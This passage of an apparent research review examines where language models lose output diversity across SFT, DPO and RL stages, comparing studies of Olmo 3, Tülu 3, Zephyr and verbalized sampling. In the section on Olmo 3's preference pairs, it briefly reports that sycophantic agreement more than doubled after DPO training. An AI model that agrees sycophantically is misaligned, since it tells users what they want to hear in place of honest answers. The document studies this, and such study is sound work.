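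Some of the diversity that models lose in training comes from wrong answers. If a base model gets a sum right eight times out of 16 and makes eight different mistakes, training that fixes the mistakes lowers diversity even if the correct answers stay as varied as before. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both over all 16 answers and over the correct ones alone. The share of the loss that remains among the correct answers is real narrowing rather than the removal of mistakes.

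| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

Stories have no correct answer, so their loss of diversity can't be split this way. SFT teaches a model to stay on the subject and finish what it starts, so it probably removes most of the junk. It therefore likely accounts for a smaller share of the lost good variety than of the total diversity loss, and DPO for a larger one.

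Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made the Think models' answers less diverse. They found that suppressing the reasoning did not restore diversity and concluded that the collapse is in the model's weights. Their per-task scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries. On TL;DR, the final Think model's diversity score was 0.16 with reasoning and 0.32 without, close to the base model's 0.35. The extra diversity may not be desirable, since the quality of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries fell steeply without reasoning.

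### Who judged Olmo 3's preference pairs

Olmo 3 is a weak test of human taste because the published accounts of its preference data list no pairs rated by people. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's technical report, describes a method called delta learning, in which the team paired each answer from Qwen3 32B, a strong model from Alibaba, with a deliberately worse one. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the worse answers came from Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model of the same family. The method assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so nobody had to choose between them.

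All of the Think line's roughly 200,000 pairs are of this kind. The Instruct line has 125,000 of them, another 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. People wrote some of the prompts, but prompt writers don't choose the winning answer.

Such pairs can still teach unintended habits. The sycophancy paper found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage, and that training on delta-learning pairs alone led to a higher rate than training on GPT-judged pairs alone. Delta-learning pairs could also teach a preference for typical text. A base model is likely to assign higher probability to the winning answers, since a weak model's unlikely words are often mistakes. Scoring the published pairs with a base model would test this.

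Human preferences might also have influenced Olmo 3 earlier, through SFT. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers in the Think line's 2.3 million SFT examples, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the size of the drop in diversity to this narrow sourcing. If human preference data had already made those two models less diverse, Olmo 3 would have inherited the loss by imitating them. A comparison of stages would then make SFT look responsible for a loss that began in the other models' preference training. Example answers can also be conventional because whoever wrote them was cautious, without any influence from preference pairs.

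The Olmo 3 results are therefore evidence against the claim that preference pairs, whoever judged them, cause most of the collapse, but they provide much less evidence about human raters.

### Studies that place the loss at preference training

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, reached the opposite conclusion with two earlier models from the same developer, OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They took 53 story prompts from Reddit, each with at least 50 human stories, and had every checkpoint write 50 stories per prompt. Diversity fell during both SFT and DPO, but it fell more during DPO. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had little effect.

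The evidence for DPO's larger effect comes mainly from two measures that compare the models' stories with the human ones. One is the share of human stories that fall within the range the model covers. A model can score low on it by writing varied stories of a kind that Reddit users don't write, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model repeats itself more. Each model story began with the first 20 tokens of a human one to keep base models on task. This adds some variety to every checkpoint's stories and could hide part of the collapse.

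In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) attributes the loss of diversity more firmly to DPO. Liu used Zephyr, whose checkpoints also appeared in the work on judges, and asked each checkpoint 200 factual questions ten times, then grouped similar answers into clusters. All ten answers fell into one cluster for none of the questions with the base model, three (1.5%) after SFT and eight (4.0%) after DPO.

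The number of completely uniform questions changes only once diversity has almost gone, so relying on it tends to attribute the loss to whichever stage comes last. The average number of clusters per question fell almost equally at the two stages, from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO. Another of Liu's measures, the average uncertainty per token, does support the DPO account. It fell from 1.18 nats to 1.06 after SFT and 0.78 after DPO, and it is closer to what the sharpening formula describes. But Zephyr's preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 was the judge, so this is again not a test of human raters.

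Later work has repeated the main claim without these details. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites Liu for the claim that SFT preserves diversity and DPO reduces it.

Zhang and colleagues asked each checkpoint of Tülu 3 70B to continue poems and scored the diversity of the continuations. The base model scored 45.4%, the SFT model 20.8% and the DPO model 10.8%. They emphasise the drop at DPO, but about 70% of the total loss had happened by the end of SFT.

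The next table shows these results as percentages of the base model's diversity. The Zephyr row uses the average number of clusters.

| Model and task | After SFT | After DPO | Share of the remainder that DPO removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 11% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 37% |
| Tülu 3 70B, poems | 46% | 24% | 48% |
| Zephyr 7B, factual questions | 93% | 86% | 7% |

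SFT removed more diversity than DPO in three of the four rows and about the same amount in the fourth. The last column gives more support to the typicality account, because on poems DPO halved the diversity that remained after SFT. Poems are the only purely creative task in the table, so preference training may reduce diversity more on creative tasks than the Olmo 3 averages suggest. The Olmo 3 stories are evidence against this, because DPO removed only 15% to 18% of their remaining diversity.

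Preference training does not always reduce diversity. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), 1,000 steps of DPO or reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised the reward without reducing the number of functionally different responses, and sometimes increased that number. The KL coefficients were 0.01 and 0.001, so low that the sharpening formula would predict heavy concentration if training had reached its optimum. However, the model had already been through post-training, so it may have had little diversity left to lose, like Olmo 3 Think after SFT.

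### One-sided data under any method

Studies may disagree about which stage reduces diversity partly because they use different data. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, held the data fixed and changed the method. They used everyday dilemmas in which each of two answers expresses one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six such values, they trained one copy of each model toward each side, for 12 runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

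All three methods made the trained side dominant by default. Under SFT, the models chose it on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first epoch, even when the base model had leaned the other way. The effect carried over to topics absent from training and to answers in the models' own words. In some RLHF runs, the team flipped the preference label on 25% or 45% of the training questions. Flipping 45% leaves a 55% majority, close to the 57% lean toward typical text in HelpSteer.

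SFT can therefore narrow a model's output without any preference pairs when the example answers all lean the same way. Dierking and colleagues made their training data one-sided on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how one-sided ordinary training data are.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) studied SFT alone on more ordinary data in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. The better the models fitted the SFT examples, the less varied their stories became, and adding more examples reduced variety further. Among released Qwen and Llama models, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories. Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models copy the narrow range of subjects in the SFT data more faithfully.

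They then intervened on this mechanism. During pretraining, each document came with a short description of features such as its topic and setting, and the model learned to write the description before the text. During SFT, the model learned how to respond given a description, but the training did not update its choice of descriptions, which preserved the spread of subjects learned in pretraining. The resulting models lost a sixth as much diversity as ordinary SFT models in the best case, and a 2.5-billion-parameter version closed about 85% of the gap to its base model on stories. This is good causal evidence that SFT narrows subject matter, but it doesn't show how much further preference data would narrow it.

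### What the collapsed stories contain

The typicality account also predicts that a model should collapse onto the base model's favourite answers. The lighthouse stories fit this prediction poorly. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found "lighthouse" in about half of them. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 in contemporary novels and 4.0 in the web fiction used to pretrain Olmo 3. A model that simply exaggerated its pretraining data would give its heroes much more common names.

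Word counts are an imperfect guide to a base model's probabilities, which depend on the prompt. A bare request such as "Write a story" might lead the model to imitate a small part of the web where the name Elias is common. Scoring lighthouse stories and ordinary ones under a base model after that prompt would show whether this happens, but the study did not do this.

It traced the words through Olmo 3's post-training data. At least one of 11 stock words, including "Elias" and "lighthouse", appears in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. The rise fits the idea that preference data favour such stories, but the DPO figure covers only the winning answers. If the losing answers contain the words just as often, the DPO data do not favour those words.

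### Asking for answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues based a prompting method called verbalized sampling on the typicality account, and people often take its success as support for the account. The method asks a model for several responses, such as five coffee jokes, and a probability for each. The table shows the average diversity score across the models they tested, with 100% as the maximum.

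| Task | One response per request | A list of responses | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

The values in the last column are 1.6 to 2.1 times those in the first, but asking for a plain list, with no mention of probability, already gives 59% to 89% of that gain. A model that writes five jokes in a row can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate requests. Human ratings of similarity show the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes scored 1.83 with single requests, 2.93 with a list and 3.01 with probabilities.

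Mozo Quesada and colleagues showed that the method works in practice for character names, using 20 models and 44,782 stories. In their version, the model wrote a story with blanks for the names, then proposed several sets of names with probabilities. This cut the chance that two characters share a name by 89% on average. Giving models a list of banned names worked less well because they began overusing other names.

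The most quoted figure, that verbalized sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity, comes from a single test, of Tülu 3 70B's poems after DPO. Single requests kept only 23.8%. With verbalized sampling, diversity stayed at around 30% after SFT, after DPO and in the final model, compared with 45.4% for the base model. The method thus undid the loss at DPO but only part of the loss at SFT. Preference training may have changed what the model does by default, while SFT changed what it could readily produce. Alternatively, the third of the base model's diversity that was not recovered may have come mostly from bad poems.

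Neither reading explains why the variety was hidden. Whether a model was narrowed by its SFT examples, by errors in a reward model or by raters' taste for the familiar, it would presumably respond to the same prompt in the same way. The results show that much of the variety survives training, which is compatible with each of these explanations.

The variety does not always survive training. Dierking and colleagues found that, as training went on, their models became less able to argue for the other side when told to. In most failures, the model could no longer recognise which answer expressed the requested view. More varied answers are also not necessarily less typical. Asking Zephyr for improbable stories, for example, did not make its stories less predictable.

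### Changing the preference data

The most direct test would be to remove the bias toward typical text from a set of preference pairs, train on the result and measure diversity. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe two methods that come close to this. Diverse Preference Optimization selects preference pairs by the rarity as well as the quality of the answers, and the other method adds novelty and surprise to the signal DPO learns from.

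These methods add a push toward unusual text rather than removing a push toward typical text. If a model trained this way writes more varied stories, that shows preference data can increase diversity, but not that ordinary pairs favor typical text. A test of the typicality account should compare training on the original pairs with training on a version in which the winner is no more probable than the loser on average, keeping the prompts and number of pairs the same and the quality similar. The starting model must still have diversity to lose, which rules out models like Olmo 3 Think after SFT.
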